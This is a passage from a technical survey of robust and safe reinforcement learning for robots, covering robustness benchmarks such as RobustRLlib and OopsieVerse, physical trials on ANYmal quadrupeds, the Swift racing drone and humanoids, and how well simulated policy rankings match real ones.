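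The robustness test used the cart and pole, varying the pole's length in one sweep and adding random noise to the commands in the other. Training PPO with domain randomization over pole lengths made it more robust to a changed length. RAP, which trains against a population of adversaries that alter the commands, did well under command noise but was weaker when the length changed. Each method helped most against the type of disturbance used in its training. Vinitsky and colleagues had warned that this could happen with adversaries of this kind.

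The two model-based controllers, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) and GP-MPC, were less affected by pole length than the learned policies were. LQR computes its commands from a linear approximation of the dynamics, while GP-MPC plans ahead with a physical model corrected by a Gaussian process fitted to data. The model-based controllers had no such advantage under command noise. Yuan and colleagues suspect that GP-MPC suffered because it updated its commands less often, which let the noise build up.

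The comparison favours the model-based controllers because they started with the equations of motion, while PPO had to learn everything from trial and error. The parameters in those equations did not have to be accurate. In a separate balancing test, GP-MPC began with parameters overestimated by 150% and still closely matched an LQR that had the true values. PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to perform as well as GP-MPC did before it learned anything from data. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the prior model. An engineer who has reasonable equations for a robot therefore gives up an advantage by ignoring them, but such equations are much harder to write and to plan with for a legged robot with changing ground contact.

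The benchmark also measured how the share of time spent violating the limits changed as the amount of training data grew. GP-MPC and a filter based on a learned control barrier function needed far less data to reduce violations than PPO with Dalal and colleagues' safety layer. After training, all three satisfied the limits about equally well. Ordinary PPO also violated the limits less as it learned, but more than the two model-based methods.

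In one test, the quadrotor had to follow a path that went outside its permitted area, so it could not complete the task safely. GP-MPC stayed within the limits and followed the path as far as they allowed. PPO with the safety layer had fewer violations than a controller with a wrong model and no learning, but it did not balance path following and safety well. Tests that put the task in conflict with the limits are useful because a policy can otherwise look safe only because its task never takes it near a limit.

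Yuan and colleagues present these results mainly to demonstrate the software and caution that such comparisons depend on careful tuning. The balancing task is also far simpler than walking.

### Broader sets of disturbances

Several of SPiDR's test tasks come from the Real-World RL suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released in 2020. The suite can also simulate delays and faulty sensors. Zouitine and colleagues' Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS, 2024) compares four robust algorithms on continuous control tasks, mostly under changed dynamics. According to Chen and colleagues, RRLS does not test delay.

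*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) widened the range of tasks and disturbances. It has more than sixty tasks, from simple hoppers to humanoids and robot hands, and can disturb what the robot senses, the reward it receives, the commands it sends or the environment itself. The disturbances can be random or adversarial and occur at every step or only occasionally.

The benchmark distinguishes disturbances present during both training and testing from those that appear only in testing. Gu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the simulated half-cheetah's sensor readings or commands. PPO's return fell quickly as the noise grew, particularly when it appeared only after training.

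Most of their results for robust and safe algorithms come from tests where the disturbance was already present during training. For example, one test used a method called OMPO to train a four-legged robot while gravity varied between one and two times normal and the wind changed. The robot earned much less reward than it did under constant conditions. This shows that changing conditions make learning harder, but not how a trained policy would handle a change it had never encountered.

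Tests of safe algorithms have the same limitation. Gu and colleagues trained a two-legged walker with two constrained methods, CRPO and PCRPO, and added noise to its commands or to the cost it observed. CRPO's performance declined quickly. PCRPO performed better with noise than without it, and Gu and colleagues suggest that suitable disturbances may improve training. They trained each method with three seeds, so the improvement could also be due to chance.

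Another experiment in the same study used a language model as the adversary. The model received a description of the task and the robot's current state and reward, and returned false sensor readings. These readings reduced PPO's return more than uniform random noise of the same range did, and the loss was greater when they came every 100 steps than every 500. The experiment did not compare the language model with a trained adversary such as ATLA's, so it does not show which finds more harmful disturbances.

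### RobustRLlib

RobustRLlib runs 17 robust algorithms through the same tests, more than its predecessors did. They include RARL, domain randomization, RAMU, SPiDR and two versions of ATLA. It also runs six standard algorithms for comparison. Some of the algorithms learn online, by trying actions in a simulator. Others learn offline, from a fixed set of about a million recorded steps, and cannot try new actions.

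The tests cover 273 perturbation configurations, each a particular disturbance at one setting. The largest group, of 220 configurations, changes one condition at a time in walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. These tests include 20 of the algorithms, 14 robust and six standard. Another 44 configurations compare types of disturbance on the hopper, and the remaining nine include combinations of disturbances.

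On average, the robust algorithms scored higher than the standard ones at all four levels of difficulty. On the scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the hardest, so in absolute terms they added the least protection when the disturbances were most severe. They did not necessarily lose their relative advantage, because both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew, and if both scores had halved, the lead would have halved too.

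Part of the robust methods' lead comes from the algorithms they build on. A robust method based on a strong standard algorithm can beat the average standard algorithm even if its robustness feature has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared robust methods with their own base algorithms, where a matching one was available. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which they calculated by repeatedly resampling the training seeds.

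| Type of robust method | Lead over its own base algorithm | Lead over the average standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule (such as ATLA) | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, changed simulator (such as domain randomization and RARL) | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
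| Offline, generated predictions of the future | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

The first column better measures what robustness features add. By that measure, both online types help, but two of the three offline types have no clear benefit. Offline methods with generated predictions have the largest lead over the average standard algorithm, but their lead over their own base algorithm is only a quarter as large. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed data may not contain enough variety for offline methods to learn robust behaviour.

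Even in the first column, some of ATLA's lead may come from extra training. Both versions of ATLA trained for about 5 million steps, while ordinary PPO trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues chose these step counts to match the original ATLA experiments.

### Targets, delays and combinations

Each robust method is designed for a particular type of disturbance, such as false sensor readings for ATLA or changed physics for domain randomization. In the hopper tests, the intended disturbance did not reliably predict where a method did best. Among the online methods, DR-SAC led under changed dynamics, as intended, but also under delay. ATLA-SA, a version of ATLA with memory and a penalty for abrupt changes in the policy, led under false sensor readings and also under altered commands. The leading offline method varied with the type of disturbance.

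The winning online methods did succeed on their own targets, so a method's target is still a reasonable starting point for choosing it, though a poor basis for ruling it out. These results come from one simulated robot, with 22 settings each for online and offline methods, and Chen and colleagues caution that the rankings depend on the task and the exact disturbance.

Real robots face several errors at once, so Chen and colleagues also combined disturbances. They tested ATLA-SA, their strongest online method, and RORL, their strongest offline one. For the hopper, they combined changes in friction, mass and motor strength with shoves, noisy commands and delay, using ranges adapted from a project on physical humanoids. For a simulated arm that pushes an object, they adapted the disturbances from Peng and colleagues' puck experiment and moved the goal by 25 centimetres.

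Both methods dropped to less than half their nominal scores, and the combined disturbances lowered scores more than any single one did. Changed dynamics was the most harmful single disturbance in both tasks. The second most harmful was delay for the hopper, which reduced its score by about two thirds, and the moved goal for the arm, which reduced its score by about a quarter.

The hopper's delay was only one or two control steps, or 8 to 16 milliseconds. Tan and colleagues found similar delays in the computer of a real quadruped, so this delay is realistic. The arm was tested under harsher conditions, with segment masses ranging from 0.03 to 32 times their nominal values, and few policies could be expected to cope with that.

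Varying one condition at a time would miss these combined effects, but testing every combination takes many episodes. Six conditions with five values each give 15,625 combinations, and running 20 episodes for each would take more than 300,000 episodes. Testing a random sample of combinations takes fewer episodes but may miss the worst combination.

### A drawer task with a cost budget

RobustRLlib's main scores measure task performance. Two further tasks measure safety separately, using five versions of PPO: ordinary PPO, PPO with domain randomization (DR-PPO), and PPO with ATLA, RAMU or SPiDR. Each method had three training runs and 128 test episodes per condition.

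In the first task, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid had to stay upright for 20 seconds while its commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The two policies with the highest task scores kept it upright in only about a quarter of these episodes. An engineer who chose by score alone would therefore have picked one of the less safe policies.

In the second task, a Franka robot arm had to open a drawer by more than 30 centimetres without too much movement near its joint limits. The budget for this joint-limit cost was 20 per episode. The 14 test conditions included friction, cabinet mass, motor settings and delays outside the ranges used in training. SPiDR and DR-PPO both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, but SPiDR stayed within the cost budget in 84% of episodes and DR-PPO in 0%.

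Each method was tested for more than 5,000 episodes, so bad luck in testing cannot explain such a difference. It more likely arose because DR-PPO had no cost limit during training, so nothing encouraged it to protect the joints. SPiDR had a cost limit, randomized simulators and a penalty for disagreement between simulators. Isolating the effect of that penalty would require a policy trained with the same cost limit and randomization but no penalty. RAMU does not provide this comparison because it was trained only on the nominal simulator and handles uncertainty differently.

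The result is therefore strong evidence that randomization alone does not keep a robot within a limit that was left out of its training, but much weaker evidence for SPiDR's particular method. Sixteen percent of SPiDR's episodes were over budget. SPiDR's theory is about meeting the limit on average, and the share of episodes within budget does not show whether it did. Nor does that share show how far DR-PPO exceeded the limit.

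Laixi Shi is an author of RobustRLlib and SPiDR, and a lead author of *Robust Gymnasium*. The code is public, but no independent team has yet confirmed SPiDR's advantage in these tests.

### Measuring damage directly

A joint-limit cost is a proxy for damage to the robot, and a task score usually ignores damage to anything else. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimate of physical damage to two existing simulators of household tasks. The robot and every object start with a health of 100 and lose health through strong forces, extreme temperatures or contact with liquids.

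For mechanical damage, the program splits the contact forces on each part of an object into two totals. $F_\parallel$ contains the components along the part's acceleration, which are large in an impact. $F_\perp$ contains the rest, which are large when something squeezes the part without moving it. The damage at each time step is

$$d=\Lambda\,\max\big(\alpha F_\parallel+\beta F_\perp-E,\ 0\big)$$

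where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the object's sensitivity to each type of force, $E$ is the load it can bear unharmed, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly damage builds up beyond that. If a wine glass has a threshold of 30 and a $\Lambda$ of 0.5, a load of 50 costs it 10 points of health per time step, and a load of 29 costs it nothing, however long it lasts. An object is only as healthy as its most damaged part.

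The benchmark has 32 tasks, most of which have a shortcut that causes damage. It measures how often the robot completes a task and how often it does so safely. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T without further training. GR00T is a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia that takes camera images and written instructions as input.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
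| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |
| Light a wood fire | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Move an object from the counter to the microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |

By the usual measure of success, GR00T is good at the first three tasks, but it nearly always damages something. In the last row, every successful attempt was free of damage, but the average health was only 29, so the failed attempts must have caused a lot of damage. Safe completion counts only successes, so a robot can improve its safe completion rate without doing less harm when it fails. Balaji and colleagues state that they ran 30 episodes per task, but all the percentages are multiples of four, which fits 25 episodes better.

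The damage estimate can also serve as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Balaji and colleagues subtracted a weighted sum of all damage from the reward and counted an episode as safe if the robot completed the task and every object's health stayed above 95. For policies that had already learned from demonstrations, safe completion rose from 13% to 33% when putting a cereal box on a shelf and from 20% to 100% when moving a cup of water. For a policy that learned from scratch to place a plate, it rose from almost 0% to more than 80%.

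These experiments used the same formula to calculate the penalty and to evaluate the result. If the threshold for a glass is too high, the policy can learn to press on it with a force that would break a real glass but counts as harmless in the simulator. This is a real risk because people set the thresholds by hand, and Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas only approximate how objects break, burn or get wet.

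A small experiment on a physical Franka arm provides some independent support for the damage estimates. It compared two policies that had learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. One learned only from demonstrations in which no object's health fell below 95, and it toppled fragile objects or spilled water on a laptop in 15% of 20 trials. The other learned from demonstrations by people who could not see the health estimates, and it did so in 75%.

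None of these experiments sweeps over perturbations, so they do not show how much more damage a policy would cause with a heavier cup or a stickier door. An engineer could measure this by running the same sweep as before and recording both health and return at each setting.

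## Trials on physical robots

Trials on physical robots can reveal errors that a perturbation sweep misses, because a sweep can change only what the simulator includes. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes such an error. The simulator first represented the ground as a map of heights, which made the front of each stair slightly sloped instead of vertical. The policy learned to exploit the slope and transferred poorly to real stairs, so the team rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes.

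Researchers have less control over physical trials than over simulations. They cannot set the friction of a forest floor, for example, and every run takes time and may break the robot. Most teams therefore run a policy only a few times, under conditions they cannot repeat exactly, and often without testing a second policy for comparison.

### ANYmal over natural terrain

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) reports outdoor trials of a learned controller on two generations of the four-legged ANYmal robot. The controller used joint sensors and an inertial sensor but no camera. It was trained in simulation only on rigid ground, but the robots crossed mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water.

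The same controller drove two ANYmals in the Urban Circuit of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots search underground sites. The robots completed four 60-minute missions without a failure. The rules allowed people to steer the robots remotely but not to touch them, so nobody could catch a robot or set it back on its feet. Four missions without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% per mission, at 95% confidence.

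Lee and colleagues also tested an older, model-based controller. It averaged 0.20 metres per second on both moss and mud, while the learned controller averaged 0.45 on moss and 0.34 on mud. These averages exclude the older controller's failures, after which a person had to reset the robot, so they understate the difference. Indoors, the team tested both controllers with a 10-kilogram load on the robot, 22.7% of its weight, which was not included in training. In ten trials at each step height, the learned controller climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, while the older one could not climb any.

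Training included random friction, pushes and sensor noise, along with a learned model of the motors. No experiment removed the randomization to measure its effect. Lee and colleagues tested the effects of the policy's memory, the two-stage training and the gradual increase in terrain difficulty, but in simulation. For example, a sideways push of 50 newtons moved the robot 35.5% less off course when the policy had two seconds of memory than when it had 0.02 seconds. They also report that randomization and a realistic motor model were not enough by themselves for rough terrain.

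The 2022 controller added a map of the terrain from laser scanners or depth cameras. An ANYmal using this controller hiked a 2.2-kilometre loop on the Etzel, a Swiss mountain, with 120 metres of climbing. The hike took 78 minutes, two more than a hiking planner's estimate for people. The robot did not fall, and people intervened only to reattach a shoe and change batteries. In the finals of the Subterranean Challenge, four ANYmals covered more than 1,700 metres with the same controller, again without a fall. If the terrain was equally difficult throughout and falls are independent, the absence of falls over the combined 3.9 kilometres is compatible with a rate of up to 0.8 falls per kilometre.

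Miki and colleagues compared the new controller with the 2020 one in ten trials at each of several step heights. The older controller began to fail on steps of 20 centimetres, while the new one was reliable up to 30.5 centimetres. On an obstacle course, the older controller got stuck on all three obstacles, and people had to lift and push the robot so it could continue.

These tests measure the benefit of seeing the terrain, but not the separate effects of the safety measures used in training. The team randomized masses, pushes and foot friction. The reward penalized high torque, slipping feet and collisions of the shanks and knees, and an episode ended if the body hit the ground or tilted too far, or if a motor exceeded its torque limit. Any of these measures may have prevented falls during the mountain hike.

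### Racing drones

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced an autonomous quadrotor called Swift against three human champions in three-lap races on a 75-metre track with seven gates.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human time. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two occurred because it was slower. Swift lost 8 of 25 races through collisions, a rate that would be unacceptable for almost any other flying robot.

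During training, a crash subtracted 5 from the reward and ended the episode, and the reward also favoured smooth commands. But the policy received no information about its opponent, so it could not learn to avoid the other drone. It aimed for the fastest expected time even when it was well ahead, whereas the human pilots could slow down to protect a lead.

To train Swift, Kaufmann and colleagues flew an initial policy for about 50 seconds on the real track and measured the errors in the simulator's motion and in the drone's position estimates. They added models of these errors to the simulator, instead of randomizing the drone's dynamics, and trained the policy further. In simulated tests with realistic dynamics or noisy position estimates, Swift completed the track, but a policy trained with domain randomization could not finish a lap. The comparison favoured Swift because the test noise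 came from the same error model as its training noise. When the other methods also had access to the noise model, they completed more of the track, but only Swift finished reliably. The team did not repeat the comparison on the physical drone.

*One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) compares different amounts of randomization on real racing drones. The reward in real flights rose as randomization decreased from 30% to 10%, but with no randomization the drone no longer passed through the gates. The difference between simulated and real flights also grew as the ranges narrowed. The 10% policy flew best even though its simulated flights predicted its real ones less accurately than the 30% policy's did.

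Each network controlled the drone for three 12-second flights, starting with a full battery and ending with a nearly empty one. This covered a real change in motor power, but 36 seconds per network is too short to estimate a crash rate. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar range, varying thrust, drag and inertia by 10% and mass by 5%. It also adds delays of up to 40 milliseconds and moves the policies to real drones with no further training.

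### Comparisons on the same hardware

Few trials have enough runs to compare damage rates. The ANYmal experiment by Ovinnikov and colleagues, with 300 step crossings per method, is unusually large. Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are smaller, but several revealed failures that had not appeared in simulation.

*Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator* (2025) removed parts of the training for a walking robot with an arm and tested the resulting policies in simulation and on the robot. Training without randomized images made the simulated task easier and raised the success rate there, but the real robot did worse than with the full method. Removing the reward for retracting the arm after a grasp reduced performance more on the real robot than in simulation, because play in the gears made the outstretched arm shake, and the shoulder motors worked close to their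 torque limits and overloaded more often.

Training scores can be misleading. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) found that, for a small quadruped that climbs steps, less randomization led to faster learning and a higher final reward because it made the training task easier. The policy with the highest training reward was therefore less prepared for the real robot.

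*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that commonly used randomization settings failed on a legged robot whose joints tended to stick. The team first added small amounts of static friction during repeated rounds of training, but the resulting policies made the robot shake so badly that it could hardly stand. Training over a much wider range of static friction worked.

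*Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trained policies to lift a block using different kinds of command, then tested each kind in 12 trials on a real robot arm. Policies that commanded small changes in the hand's position and orientation lifted the block faster in simulation, but on the real arm they often dragged it towards the base and failed to lift it. Policies that commanded the hand's velocity failed every real trial, often because the arm left its permitted workspace or drifted into an unstable posture.

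For each kind of command, the study tested the two policies that did best in simulation and reported the one that did better on the real arm. Reporting the better of two results raises the success rates. For example, if both policies had a 50% chance of success in each of 12 trials, the better result would average 58%. The selection also makes the failure of velocity commands more convincing, because even the better policy never succeeded.

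*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) compares methods for keeping joint movements within limits, including DeCap and CaT, which ends training episodes at random after violations. The hardware measurements are averages over three runs in which a Unitree G1 followed identical walking paths. Identical paths make the comparison fairer, but averages can hide short violations. In one recording, upper-body joint speeds repeatedly jumped past the limit with CaT but stayed within it with DeCap.

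It is also hard to measure how well a falling policy protects a physical robot. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a researcher pushed a G1 that was walking in place and switched to the falling policy at the same moment. Images and videos show the robot bracing itself with its limbs. Measuring how much damage this prevents would require pushing the robot equally hard many times without the falling policy, which could break it.

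### How much real data a transfer uses

Engineers call a transfer zero-shot if the policy runs on the robot without further training there. The team may still have used data from the robot.

| Trial | Data from the real robot | Use of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, 2020 and 2022 | Recordings of the motors | A learned motor model in the simulator |
| *Versatile Loco-Manipulation* | Torque and speed of the knee joints | Corrected torque limits in the simulator |
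| Swift | About 50 seconds of flight | Further training in a corrected simulator |
| *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* | Movements during learning | Training on the robot itself |

*Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) describes its deployment as zero-shot but reports that accurate torque limits were critical. The team first ran a policy with inaccurate limits on the robot. They recorded data from the robot's knee joints and adjusted the simulator until the same commands produced similar motion. The final policy's success without further training therefore does not show that the first attempt would have been safe.

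Other methods learn a correction from real runs. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) compares its zero-shot method with ASAP, which uses recordings of the physical robot to learn how to adjust each command. Because the recordings come from one machine, ASAP's correction depends on that machine's errors. SPiDR's penalty weight has a related problem because the team refined it on the same robots they later used for the tests.

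Training entirely on the robot avoids the sim-to-real gap but puts the robot at risk from the start. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) trains a physical quadruped with penalties that grow, and a main-task weight that shrinks, as the robot nears its limits. It describes near-zero violations during learning as a goal that constrained methods still cannot guarantee. An earlier six-legged robot learned to walk in 20 minutes without falling, but largely because its six legs made it stable, an advantage that two-legged robots lack.

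### Whether simulated rankings hold on real robots

If a simulator ranks policies correctly, an engineer can discard the worst ones without putting them on a robot. Researchers test this by running the same policies in both settings and comparing the scores. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses three measures. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation compares only the order. For $n$ policies without ties, it is

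$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s simulated and real ranks. Both correlations are 1 for perfect agreement.

The third measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), accounts for how much a wrong order matters. If $R_i$ is policy $i$'s real score and $S_i$ its simulated score,

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_i\max_j\Big(|R_i-R_j|\;\mathbf 1\big[(S_i<S_j)\ne(R_i<R_j)\big]\Big)$$

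The bracket is 1 if the simulator reverses the order of two policies and 0 otherwise. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports MMRV alongside Pearson correlation because a high correlation does not directly show that the simulator ranks the policies correctly. In this invented example, two simulators each reverse one pair of policies.

| | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 70% | 75% |
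| Policy B | 85% | 75% | 70% |
| Policy C | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Policy D | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| MMRV (percentage points) | | 2.5 | 15 |

Simulator 1 ranks two almost equally good policies in the wrong order, while Simulator 2 ranks a policy above one that succeeds twice as often. Both simulators get the same Spearman correlation.

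Simulated rankings of policies have agreed well with real ones in several recent tests of robot arms. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulator reconstructed from the real scene ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, with Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real results. But with only three policies, a random ordering would be correct one time in six on each task. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tests policies from 20 starting configurations per task in a learned simulator and finds strong correlations with real results on all four tasks.

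*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) tests only whether a simulator can be used to identify the better of two policies. The simulated results identified it in eight of nine combinations of scene and task, and random guessing would do at least as well 2% of the time. However, if one policy was usually better, always choosing it could have done just as well. The simulated success rates were wrong by an average of 31 percentage points.

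The simulators' errors in absolute success rates also differ in direction. *DREAM*'s simulator mostly underestimated success by 7 to 14 points, while the learned simulator slightly overestimated it, so a correction from one simulator cannot be applied to another.

A simulator that ranks policies correctly helps an engineer choose one, but the ranking cannot show that the policy meets a safety limit. In one example, a simulator that models a dry floor correctly ranks a slow gait as safer than a fast one on a slippery floor, but it predicts that the fast gait falls in 4% of episodes when the real rate on the slippery floor is 15%.

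Rankings by task success may also differ from rankings by safety. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) ranked five policies in simulation and in physical tests with disturbances. The two rankings were identical under a reward for task performance, but their Spearman correlation fell as low as −0.3 under a reward that emphasised stability. Using a worst-case estimate of the simulated reward raised the correlation to 0.3 when the simulations had no disturbances and to 0.9 when they did. A random order of five policies would reach 0.9 or more only 4% of the time, but the study compared several estimates, so one high value is weaker evidence than the 4% suggests.

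### What else keeps the robot safe

During a trial, the policy is rarely the robot's only protection, so the log should record both falls and emergency stops. Suppose a person with an emergency stop watches the fast gait on a dry floor for 1,000 episodes, and the robot would fall 40 times if left alone. If the person prevents 30 of those falls, the robot falls only 10 times, or in 1% of episodes. Counting every stop as a failure too gives at least 40 failures, and more if the person sometimes stops a robot that would have recovered.

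Electronic limits can also hide a policy's mistakes. On the real arm in the comparison of commands, leaving the workspace ended the trial, so a policy that would have hit something was recorded only as unsuccessful. In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026), drawing too much current triggers a protective shutdown, but a shutdown cannot help when the robot lands too fast, which can fracture it instantly. The team therefore ended training episodes when the policy exceeded the limit on current or landing speed.

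A person or another system, not the controller, also chooses where the robot goes. Lee and colleagues state that their blind robot will walk off a cliff if commanded to. Miki and colleagues warn that even a robot with terrain sensing might step off a narrow ledge, because the policy treats areas hidden from the sensors as continuous ground. A hike without a fall is therefore evidence about the controller only on a chosen trail with people nearby, and does not show that the robot could roam the mountains safely on its own.

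The choice of site can also favour the policy. Swift raced on the track where the team had recorded its errors. This did not make the race unfair, because the human champions had a week to practise on the same track, but the results do not show how Swift would fly elsewhere. Kaufmann and colleagues caution that a change in lighting can make its vision system fail. Human pilots can sometimes recover after a crash, but Swift had not learned to do so.

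Teams also choose which policies to test. Kumar and colleagues did not run a policy without adaptation on their quadruped, to avoid damage, and the *Post-Convergence* study used a different group of policies for its tests with disturbances because those tests were riskier. Such choices are sensible, but they can leave the most dangerous policies out of the published results.

*ReLoco* (2026) trains a 64.5-kilogram humanoid to walk and to get up after a fall. It sorts the outcomes of hardware trials into continued walking, recovery followed by a return to the task, and protection events.
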